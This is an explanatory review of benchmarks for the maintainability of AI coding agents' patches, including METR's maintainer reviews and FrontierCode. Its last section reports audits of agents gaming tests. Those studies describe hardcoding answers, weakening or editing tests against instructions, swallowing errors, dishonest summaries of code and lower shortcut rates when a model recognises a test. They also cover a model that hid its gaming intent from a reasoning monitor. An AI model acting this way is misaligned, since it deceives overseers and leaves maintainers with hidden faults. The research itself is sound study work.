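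When the messages also listed functions with a complexity above 6, erosion fell almost to zero in all four models. Much of the drop came from splitting functions. When Chapados and colleagues merged single-use functions back into the code that called them for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, only 8% to 18% of the reduction in erosion remained. The programs had also become simpler, with 14% to 21% fewer branches in total. Still, the two ideas of quality in this research can conflict, because an agent can lower its erosion score by writing the single-use helpers that count as over-engineering elsewhere.

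### Long sequences of changes in real projects

Two other benchmarks test agents over many changes to existing open-source projects. They measure maintainability by whether the software keeps working, which avoids the problems of scoring style.

SWE-CI, the source of the comparison with human patches, has 100 tasks from 68 Python repositories. On average, the old and new versions are 233 days and 71 commits apart. One agent, the architect, reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements. A second, the programmer, changes the code to meet them, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times. For each round, Chen and colleagues calculate the progress made towards the new version:

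a = (tests passing now − tests passing at the start) / (tests passing in the new version − tests passing at the start)

If fewer tests pass than at the start, they divide the loss by the starting number instead, so a value of −1 means that the agent broke everything. The overall score, called EvoScore, is a weighted average over the rounds:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱa(i) / Σ γⁱ

A value of γ above 1 gives more weight to later rounds. Suppose one agent scores 0.6 in each of three rounds, and another goes from 0.2 to 0.6 to 0.9. The steady agent leads 0.60 to 0.57 with γ = 1, but the improving agent leads 0.71 to 0.60 with γ = 2.

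EvoScore is based on the idea that a good early design leads to better results later, but an agent can also do well later because it is good at fixing bugs, whatever the design. EvoScore ranks the models in much the same order as the share of tasks they completed, so it may mostly measure general ability.

The figures for regressions, changes that break something that worked before, are easier to interpret. Most of the 20 models avoided them in fewer than a quarter of the tasks, and only two, both Claude Opus models, avoided them in more than half. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the models, though Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because the hardest requirements come last.

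*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added the control that SWE-CI lacks. The benchmark, first released as EvoClaw, divides the history of seven projects in five languages into 98 milestones, which are coherent pieces of work averaging 570 lines. The agent builds each milestone on its own earlier code in the continuous setting and on the project's real code in the independent setting.

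The score for a milestone combines two quantities. Recall is the share of the required new tests that pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks old tests:

precision = (tests fixed + 1) / (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

An average milestone has 17 required tests and 6,218 regression tests. An agent that fixes 15 of the required tests but breaks 25 regression tests has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 16/41, or 0.39. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.54, even though 99.6% of the regression tests still pass.

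Scores exceeded 80% in the independent setting, but the best score in the continuous setting was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 93% to 21%. Agents kept adding new features at a nearly steady rate, so the loss came mainly from regressions. An early bug could keep causing test failures in later milestones and spread to features that depended on the buggy code.

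GPT-5.2 scored 23.3%, while GPT-5.2-Codex, the version specialised for coding, scored 13.5%. Deng and colleagues suggest that optimising for isolated tasks may not help with long-term work. However, the next coding version, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 28.9%, and outsiders don't know how the training of the three models differed.

### Bugs and poor structure

The drop from 80% to 38% does not isolate the effect of bad design. The project's real code is human-written and works, while the agent's own code may be badly organised, wrong or both. An agent that inherits a broken function will fail later tests even if that function is neatly written.

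Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, separated the two by keeping only agent-written code that passed the existing tests. An agent then made the same further change to that code and to the human original. The agent succeeded less often on the agent-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, and most were below 8. The tasks and models differ from those in SWE-Milestone, and each sequence has only two steps, but the much smaller gap suggests that undetected bugs cause a large part of the decline in longer sequences.

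Even this smaller gap has no clear connection to the complexity or size of the inherited code. When the two versions led to different outcomes, Patel and colleagues found that neither measure predicted which version would cause the failure.

Orlanski and colleagues similarly found almost no correlation (−0.02) between a program's erosion and its pass rate at the next checkpoint. Erosion predicted the cost of the next checkpoint slightly better (0.17), but a plain count of lines was a better predictor of both pass rate (−0.21) and cost (0.50). Chapados and colleagues also detected no change in the share of hidden tests passed after removing nearly all the erosion, although they could not rule out a small loss.

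These results weaken the hope that longer training episodes would automatically reward good structure. Over three to eight checkpoints, any effect of poor structure on later success was too small to detect. Chapados and colleagues expect an effect to appear in much larger codebases and over longer sequences of changes, but nobody has tested this yet.

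## Expert review of patches that pass the tests

Erosion was a weak predictor of whether an agent's next change would succeed, but a project's maintainers may still reject badly structured code. A maintainer reviewing a pull request considers its design, its fit with the project's conventions and any bugs the tests missed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review patches that had already passed a benchmark's tests. The company Cognition had maintainers write down their standards in advance, so that software could apply them to each new model's code.

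### A first attempt with 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, the JavaScript library stdlib and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of the patches and judged none ready to merge.

Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one did not do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make each of these four mergeable, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on such tasks.

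One task asked for a function that cuts out part of a string without splitting an emoji. The agent's version began with three type checks that were not in the request or the human version. Similar defensive code makes other programs longer too.

This study covered one model and very few passing patches. The reviewers worked for METR, not for the projects. They did not review human patches in the same way, so nobody could tell how strict they were.

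### Four maintainers and 296 patches

In March 2026 METR published a larger study with four project maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI had already run Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on those tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 of the models' patches, including 265 that had passed the tests, along with 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The tasks were much smaller than those in the first study, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500.

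The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects as they stood when the issues were open. They knew that some patches came from people, but METR did not tell them which. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far the patch had come towards being mergeable. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents had not been told to write proper ones. This favoured the agents, because tests were often missing in the first study.

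A maintainer might review several models' solutions to the same issue, which could have made later reviews harsher or more lenient. METR compared earlier and later rounds and found no sign of either. Blinding may sometimes have failed, because a maintainer could recognise a patch that the project had merged, or guess from a patch's style that a model had written it.

METR counted every patch that failed the tests as a rejection. To check this assumption, the maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found a valid one for only one issue. OpenAI found many more such cases in its audit, which covered only especially difficult tasks.

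### Correcting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had merged every one. Most of the rejected ones were close. On average, the maintainers judged the human patches to be 90% of the way to being mergeable. METR therefore treated the 68% as the best score that a patch could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it:

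corrected score = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

If the maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the corrected score is 0.34/0.68 = 50%, meaning they accept the model's patches half as often as the human patches. The pass rate needs no such correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

After correcting for noise in the maintainers' decisions, the models' scores from maintainers were on average 24.2 percentage points lower than their pass rates, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The five models passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, which implies that maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the passing patches, or about 55% after the correction. METR says that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even with the correction.

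METR's standard error understates the uncertainty in the gap's size because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 68% rate, which comes from only 47 human patches. The gap is real, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between about 18 and 30 points.

The correction also assumes that reviewers who reject a third of the human patches would reject a third of equally good agent patches. If maintainers recognised some of the human patches and judged them more leniently, the 68% acceptance rate is too high and the corrected scores are too low. The comparison also favours the human patches because their authors could revise them after feedback before the projects merged them, whereas each agent had one attempt and no feedback.

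METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met the 80% mark. The models' scores were still roughly half their pass rates, so the result does not depend on maintainers rejecting patches over minor remaining issues.

### Why maintainers rejected passing patches

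Maintainers sorted their rejections into three main groups: patches that did not resolve the issue or contained bugs, patches that broke other code, and patches that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. Only the last group is direct evidence of poor code quality. The first two groups had faults that the tests missed, so the 24-point gap overstates how much working code the maintainers rejected for its quality.

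The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

| Model | Main change or difference |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Many more patches passed the tests, but maintainers found more that did not do their main job |
| Claude Opus 4, compared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Acceptance hardly rose, but many failures moved from failing the tests to poor code quality alone |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with Claude Opus 4 | The improvement was mostly in code quality |
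| GPT-5, compared with the Claude models | Code quality was substantially weaker |

Opus 4 had a higher pass rate than its predecessor, but a maintainer would send back many of the additional passing patches. Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, passed only three more tasks than Opus 4 in this sample (63 compared with 60), yet maintainers had fewer complaints about its code. Test results alone would show little of that improvement.

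GPT-5 passed 61 tasks, almost the same number as those two models, but its code had more quality problems. This difference fits the claim that tests do not reward quality.

### Is the gap growing?

METR also fitted trend lines to the models' scores by release date. Pass rates rose 9.6 points a year faster than the corrected maintainer scores. The evidence for this difference is weak because it is less than about twice its standard error, so it could easily be chance.

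| Sample | Gap in points | Yearly growth of the gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| All five models | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Models that set a new record at release | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 (5.2) | 23.7 (10.5) |

Every project had a gap, but it may have been shrinking in scikit-learn. The record-setting sample leaves out only GPT-5, so much of the apparent growth in the gap came from that one recent model, whose code quality was weak. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the large gap for pytest may partly reflect one person's standards.

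Even a firm upward trend in the gap between the pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate would not mean that passing code was getting worse. The pass rate on these tasks rose from about 32% for the oldest model in the study to 66% for the newest. If maintainers had rejected a constant 45% of passing patches, the gap would have widened from 14 points to 30, or by about 12 points a year, which is more than METR measured. The share of passing patches that maintainers accept is a better guide to quality, and the measured trend is compatible with no change in that share.

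METR also expressed the scores as time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' reviews. Both estimates are rough, because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it.

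### What better instructions or newer models might change

METR expects that better prompts and a chance to respond to feedback would fix many of the problems, particularly violations of a project's conventions, and it does not argue that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The maintainers also reviewed the patches without the automated tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. In a live project, an agent could use those checks to correct formatting faults before a maintainer saw them. Acceptance rates in live projects also include patches accepted after the maintainer asked for revisions.

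The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025, and several generations have followed. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports a caution from Joel Becker, one of the study's four researchers, that even a tenfold shortfall disappears quickly if capabilities double every three to six months. That argument is about capability in general, so maintainers would have to review newer patches to find out whether it holds for their standards. Repeating the study for each release would be slow because every patch needs a reviewer who knows the project.

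### How FrontierCode scores a patch

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode collects the maintainers' judgement only once. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines for tests, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

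Each task has its own list of criteria, which can use several kinds of check:

| What the criterion covers | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Hidden tests run on the changed project |
| Correct behaviour in open-ended tasks | A language model first adapts the tests or the code so that names and wording match |
| Existing behaviour, build and formatting | The project's own commands must finish without an error |
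| The agent's tests | They must fail on the old code |
| Scope | The patch may change only certain files or a limited number of lines |
| Code quality | A language model compares the patch with a written standard |

Adapting the tests addresses the problem of narrow tests, which OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. It also lets a language model alter the test environment, so a mistake by that model could make a wrong solution pass or a correct one fail.

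The check on the agent's own tests catches any test that passes on both the old code and the fixed code, and so could not have detected the bug. However, a test that calls a newly added function will always fail on the old code, because the function does not exist there. The check is therefore better at identifying empty tests than at measuring how thorough the others are.

Limits on scope address unrelated changes, which hidden tests cannot detect. An agent that fixes a bug and also reorganises three unrelated files may pass every test, but the maintainer has to review all four changes. The limits may forbid changes to certain files, cap the number of changed lines or, with a language model as judge, confine the change to one function.

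Maintainers mark each criterion as blocking or non-blocking. If a patch fails any blocking criterion, they would refuse to merge it, and it scores zero. Non-blocking criteria cover qualities, such as readability, that maintainers would like but might not insist on. A patch that meets every blocking criterion scores the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria.

Suppose the blocking criteria carry 60 of 100 points. A patch that meets them all, plus non-blocking criteria worth 25 points, scores 85%. Cognition runs each model five times on every task and averages the results. If two attempts score 85% and three score zero because they miss a blocking criterion, the average is 34%. A low average can therefore come from a model that sometimes writes excellent patches.

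Before a task entered the benchmark, its author tried to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and a good one rejected. The author also wrote four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread out. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement on SWE-Bench Pro's error rate, but they apply that figure to wrongly accepted solutions in one place and to all grading errors in another.

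### Two ways to print a warning

One FrontierCode task shows how two patches can behave identically but differ in quality. The task comes from jsonschema, a C++ project that printed warnings from many places in its code. The agent had to write one function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that adds the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to standard error, the channel programs use for diagnostics. The agent then had to use this function for every warning in the project.

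Some warnings have several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this shortened example:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n"
              << "Some files may stop working.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through it and printed the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes identifiers.\n";
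std::cerr << "Some files may stop working.\n";
```

Today both versions print the same two lines in the same place. Suppose the maintainer later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file. The first version would then send the whole message to the file, but the second would send only the first line and still print the other on the user's screen, without its prefix. The maintainer would have to find and correct every such message by hand, which the new function was supposed to make unnecessary.

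A hidden test that compares the printed output gives the same result for each version. An engineer could write a test that distinguishes them by temporarily redirecting the output of `LOG_WARNING()` and checking that nothing still goes to standard error. But the engineer would have to foresee the later change, whereas a maintainer can state the design rule directly as a criterion.

Opus 4.8's patch scored zero because the criterion was blocking. That is harsh for a fault that a reviewer could point out in one sentence and an agent could fix in a minute. The fault may also not be purely one of design, because the task asked the agent to use the function for every warning. An agent that took this to mean every line of every warning would have passed.

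### Results from three versions

The June 2026 version had three sets of tasks: all 150 (Extended), the 100 hardest (Main) and the 50 hardest (Diamond). Claude Opus 4.8 led on all three, with 51.8% on Extended, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder soon reported a score of 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, alongside the same 13.4% for Opus 4.8.

Version 1.1 added a rule about internet use. As Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains, an agent may go online, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the solution. Version 2.0 followed in October with new tasks. Cognition published scores for the same eight models on both versions, including these five:

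| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition's own model) | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, the highest score in the company's comparison.

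The 13.4% score covers only the 50 hardest tasks of the original set, while the 45.5% and 49.1% scores come from a different benchmark with the same name, so the three figures do not show that the best score more than tripled in five months. On average, the reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines and 67% more files than those in version 1.1. Version 2.0 also draws its tasks from 55% more projects and adds security fixes and performance work.

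There are also 43% more blocking criteria, which lowers scores even when the code is equally good. If a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each blocking criterion, it meets all of them 60% of the time when there are ten and 49% when there are fourteen. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, the request may describe a bug in one part of the code, and the agent also has to find and fix the same bug in a similar part.

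Scores show progress only when compared within the same version of the benchmark, and even then differences can reflect the agent program as well as the model. Epoch AI notes that the models run in different agent programs, including Claude Code, Codex and Cognition's own Devin, and that each model's published score comes from its best reasoning setting.

### What a FrontierCode score measures

Code can fail a blocking criterion for reasons unrelated to style, such as giving a wrong answer, breaking an old feature or leaving a second copy of a bug unfixed. The overall score does not separate these failures from bad design, so Opus 5.5's 45.5% does not mean that more than half of its working code was unfit to merge. METR's reviewers, by contrast, started with patches that had passed a set of tests and named the reason for each rejection.

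FrontierCode also has no human baseline like METR's 68%. Lu and colleagues give no score for human contributors working under the same conditions, and an experienced developer new to a project might also fail some blocking criteria on a first attempt. Even the code that projects merged might not always pass. In version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the project's own change in 80% of tasks, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle faults in solutions taken from the projects.

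Language models do part of the grading by adapting tests and judging quality. They apply the maintainer's written criterion more uniformly than a different person for each patch would, but they can misread a patch or favour a familiar style. Human review is also an imperfect standard, since METR's maintainers disagreed with their projects' earlier decisions on about a third of the human patches.

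Cognition has a commercial interest in the FrontierCode benchmark. It sells the coding agent Devin, and its *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) used FrontierCode 1.1 to advertise Cognition's own model. It also runs Claude models inside Devin, and Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) features Silas Alberti, one of FrontierCode's creators, as a satisfied customer. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, which also prevents outsiders from checking the criteria. The scores on Epoch AI's page come from Cognition, not from a separate test.

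The results show no obvious favouritism. SWE-2 came third of the eight models on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0. Cognition made SWE-2 by giving Kimi K3 further reinforcement learning, and SWE-2 beat Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. This is a rare published comparison of one model before and after such training. Mergeability improved, but the gain could come from more correct patches, better-designed ones or both.

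Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, does report working and well-made solutions separately. It comes from Snorkel, a company that sells data to AI developers. A "basic" solution works, while a "tasteful" one must also satisfy a judge of taste and the design preferences written for the task. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives the July results. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate.

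| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Tasteful share of basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks by the basic standard and the fewest by the tasteful one. This resembles METR's result for GPT-5 but conflicts with the structural measurements in SlopCodeBench, where GPT-5.5 had much lower erosion and verbosity than Claude Opus 4.7. SlopCodeBench uses different tasks, in which agents extend their own programs, while reviewers in these studies judge changes to established projects. Code with small functions and little duplication can still ignore a project's conventions or put a feature in the wrong place, so a low erosion score doesn't show that a maintainer would approve the change.

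## Audits of agents that game tests or hide errors

Even a clumsy patch is usually an attempt at the task, but some patches pass because the agent gamed the tests instead. Gaming the tests earns the same pass-or-fail reward as an honest solution.

### Four habits and their costs

Audits of agents' code describe four main habits, each of which makes a result look better than it is and creates work for whoever maintains the code.

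| Habit | Why the pass is misleading | What it costs later |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the inputs that the tests use | Other inputs still give wrong results | The next developer can't tell whether the extra branch is a real rule or safe to delete |
| Returning the expected outputs directly | The function works nothing out | Someone has to write a feature that the project already lists as finished |
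| Weakening or skipping a test | The fault is still there | A later change can break the same behaviour without any warning |
| Catching every exception (error suppression) | The failure still happens, but nobody sees it | The trouble appears somewhere else, far from its cause |

Error suppression is the hardest of these to spot, because it can look like careful programming. This function loads a shop's discounts from a file:

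```python
import json

def load_discounts(path):
    try:
        with open(path) as f:
            return json.load(f)
    except Exception:
        return {}
```

The function passes one test with a valid file and another that expects no discounts when the file is missing. Months later, an employee adds a discount and leaves out a comma. The parser raises an error, the handler discards it, and the function returns an empty set of discounts, so the shop charges everyone full price. If the shop takes 200 orders a day and the first complaint comes after three weeks, the staff have 4,200 orders to check. Because nothing points to the file, the developer who investigates will probably start with the price calculation, which works correctly.

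Without the handler, the program would have stopped the first time it read the damaged file, with a message giving the place where parsing failed. If the shop sometimes runs without a discount file, the handler can allow for that case alone:

```python
    except FileNotFoundError:
        return {}
```

Both versions pass the same two tests.

### Keeping some tests back

One way to catch special-casing is to let the agent see most of the tests and run the rest afterwards. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, did this with 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench. The agent's folder held the visible tests and the script that ran them, and the agent could edit both. The researchers held out 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They also checked for changes to the test files, asked language models to judge the code, and reviewed the flagged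 cases themselves.

Nine of the problems turned out to be flawed, because their tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. These are the results for the other 145:

| Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4 (Claude Code) | GPT-5 (Codex) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Gemini CLI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest program, right answers | 42.1% | 77.2% | 58.6% |
| Honest program, wrong answers | 35.2% | 21.4% | 37.2% |
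| Heuristic that works only for some inputs | 20.7% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Hardcoded answers | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Changed a test file | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Deleted a test file | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Gabor and colleagues count hardcoding and modified test files as gaming, and they found five cases in 435 runs. They do not count the deletions, because Gemini removed the files only after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up. Agents gamed far more often on the nine flawed problems, where the tests themselves were wrong, hardcoding answers in nine of 27 runs. On some of those problems, a program that did not game the tests had almost no chance of passing.

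Held-out tests were an imperfect detector of gaming. Across all the problems, 14 programs passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of them gamed the tests, three used heuristics, and the other four were genuine attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions also passed the held-out tests. Some of its hardcoded programs failed even the visible tests, so an audit that examines only passing code would miss them.

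The language-model judges did better. On the 145 sound problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of gaming. However, the whole sample contained only 12 such cases, and contest solutions are short enough for a judge to read in full.

### Tests that contradict the task

The flaws in EvilGenie's nine problems were accidental. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) created similar conflicts on purpose by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. Suppose a correct function returns 4 for some input. In the one-off version of a task, the altered test expects 5. In the conflicting version, the original test stays and a second test expects 5. No program that follows the description can pass either version, so an agent's pass rate measures how often it games the tests.

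The agents could see the tests and submit up to ten times. Their instructions told them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a test that was wrong. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 54%, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which are contest problems.

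Prompt wording affected GPT-5's gaming rate much more on contest problems than on SWE-bench. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, the rate was 1% with the strict prompt and 92% with a looser one. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a looser prompt raised it from 54% to 66%.

A model with a high gaming rate on these tasks may still write sound code, because it can pass by editing the tests instead of putting a workaround in the program. Test edits accounted for more than 79% of the gaming by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on conflicting SWE-bench tasks. Gabor and colleagues argue that correcting a wrong test can be desirable, although here it broke an explicit instruction. GPT-5 and o3 more often put the workaround in the program itself, where a maintainer would have to find and remove it.

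When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, gaming fell almost to zero. The study's design partly explains this result, since an agent can hardly match a wrong answer it has never seen. Hiding the tests also made the agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still write workarounds into the program.

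Language models that monitored the runs caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. Monitors that do well on EvilGenie's short programs may therefore miss much more in a real repository, where a line that games the tests can sit among many ordinary changes.

### Reading what an agent did

Auditors can also examine the record of a run, including the commands the agent typed and the changes it submitted. Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *FrogNano* for the SWE-bench Verified runs of a small coding agent they had trained at Microsoft Research. The agent, also called FrogNano, has 4 billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 synthetic tasks with hidden tests.

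Simple rules flagged 546 of 2,499 runs as suspicious. Language models then read each one alongside the human fix, and the audit confirmed 31 as gaming. The other 94% had innocent explanations, such as an agent looking through a project's history to see when a bug first appeared.

These are the main kinds of behaviour that the audit counted as gaming:

- looking for the official fix or the hidden tests
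- weakening or skipping existing tests, or submitting changes to tests alone
- tampering with the settings that control how tests run
- adding a narrow special case that steers the reported example around the bug
- adding a broad exception handler that hides the reported error

Kim and colleagues illustrate the narrow special case with a fix for matrix calculations. The patch switched to a different method for matrices with five or more rows, the size at which the reported example began to fail. The patch left the original method broken, and someone reading the code later could not tell why the limit was five.

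The paper's totals do not agree. The 31 confirmed cases are 1.2% of 2,499 runs, but the main text gives 2.5% and a figure gives 3.07%. The paper also states that no attempt succeeded, because the grading system restored the original tests and blocked other routes. Yet an appendix presents one run as a confirmed case of effective gaming, in which the agent earned the reward with a patch almost identical to the official fix. Attempts were evidently rare, but the claim that none succeeded is doubtful.

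Most confirmed attempts involved weakening a graded test, so the overall rate is a poor measure of how often FrogNano swallowed exceptions. The audit also did not count two habits that matter to maintainers, which were reporting that tests had passed when no passing run had taken place and writing tests that could never fail. In one such test, the agent presumably meant to check that every value was at most 1 *and* at least 0, but it wrote *or*, which made the condition true of any number.

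### Figures from the laboratories

Anthropic has published gaming rates for several generations of its models in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. Gabor and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 on coding tasks chosen because they invite gaming. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers coding tasks that cannot be solved honestly. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a related rate from a later card, how often a model dishonestly summarised code.

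| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming-prone tasks: failed held-out tests | Sonnet 4: 5% | Sonnet 4.5: 1% |
| Gaming-prone tasks: flagged by a classifier | Sonnet 4: 14% | Sonnet 4.5: 1% |
| Impossible tasks: gamed, no warning in the prompt | Opus 4.6: 45.0% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| Impossible tasks: gamed, told not to | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20.0% |
| Dishonest summaries of code | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |

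Every measure improved from the earlier model to the later one. Figures from different rows are not comparable. The 1% for Sonnet 4.5 comes from tasks with an honest solution and the 45% for Opus 4.6 from tasks without one, so the higher figure does not mean that gaming returned.

Comparable rates from OpenAI and Google are harder to find. METR, the evaluator that ran the maintainer reviews, found gaming in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs (2.3%).

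EvilGenie allows a comparison across developers because it ran ten models in the same agent program. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, gamed sound problems far more than any other model. Anthropic's later reasoning models did so less and less, but there was no clear trend across all the developers. Anthropic's improvement may partly reflect the fixed set of problems, since stronger models can solve more of them without gaming and may still game harder ones.

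A low rate of shortcuts in an audit may also not carry over to ordinary work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick and tentative test of Claude Fable 5.2 in environments built to tempt models into shortcuts. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. In one environment, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%.

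In the test, Fable 5.2's descriptions of its solutions also sometimes gave slightly different numbers from the code, and the differences were enough to change what the solution did. At first, this made the grader's correct verdicts look like false alarms. A reviewer who trusts an agent's summary of its patch could also mistake a correct verdict for a false alarm.

According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that recognising a test shaped at least one of the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and in 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed behaviour, so readers can't correct the published rates for it.

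### Does training on a grader teach gaming?

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied where gaming comes from, which comparisons of finished models cannot show. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, they trained language models on a series of tasks whose rewards were easy to game, beginning with mild cases such as flattering the user. The models then sometimes gamed later tasks they had not been trained on, and in rare cases they changed the code that calculated their own reward.

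This experiment is better evidence about cause than any of the system-card figures, because the researchers controlled what the models were trained on. But they built the tasks to be gamed, so it does not show how often ordinary training on hidden tests has the same effect.

Kim and colleagues trained FrogNano on hidden tests and saw no rise in attempts at gaming. Between the first and last of five training rounds, its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 49.1% to 61.5%, while confirmed gaming stayed at or below 3.0%. FrogNano had few chances to earn a reward by gaming tests it could not see, which may be why gaming did not become more common.

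The effect of penalising test gaming during training depends on what the penalty targets. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to game the tests. With enough of this training, the model hid its intent and kept gaming. The researchers therefore advise against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning.

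An auditor's clearest evidence of gaming is a transcript in which the agent plans to fit its code to the tests. If training removes the plan from the transcript but not the behaviour, the auditor has only the code to judge by.

### Gaming or caution?

The code alone often fits two explanations. An agent might have written the handler in `load_discounts` to get past a failing test, or might just as easily have included it in the first draft, following a habit from public code of protecting every file operation. Agents do add defensive code that no test calls for, such as the three unrequested type checks that METR found in a simple string function.

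To tell the two apart, auditors can check when the handler appeared and look for a stated reason in the transcript. A handler added straight after a failed test is more suspicious than one in the first draft. Kim and colleagues also compare the patch with the official fix and ask whether it repairs the behaviour in general or only hides the reported error. A handler that catches only the right kind of exception does not count as hiding the error, particularly if the human fix has the same one.

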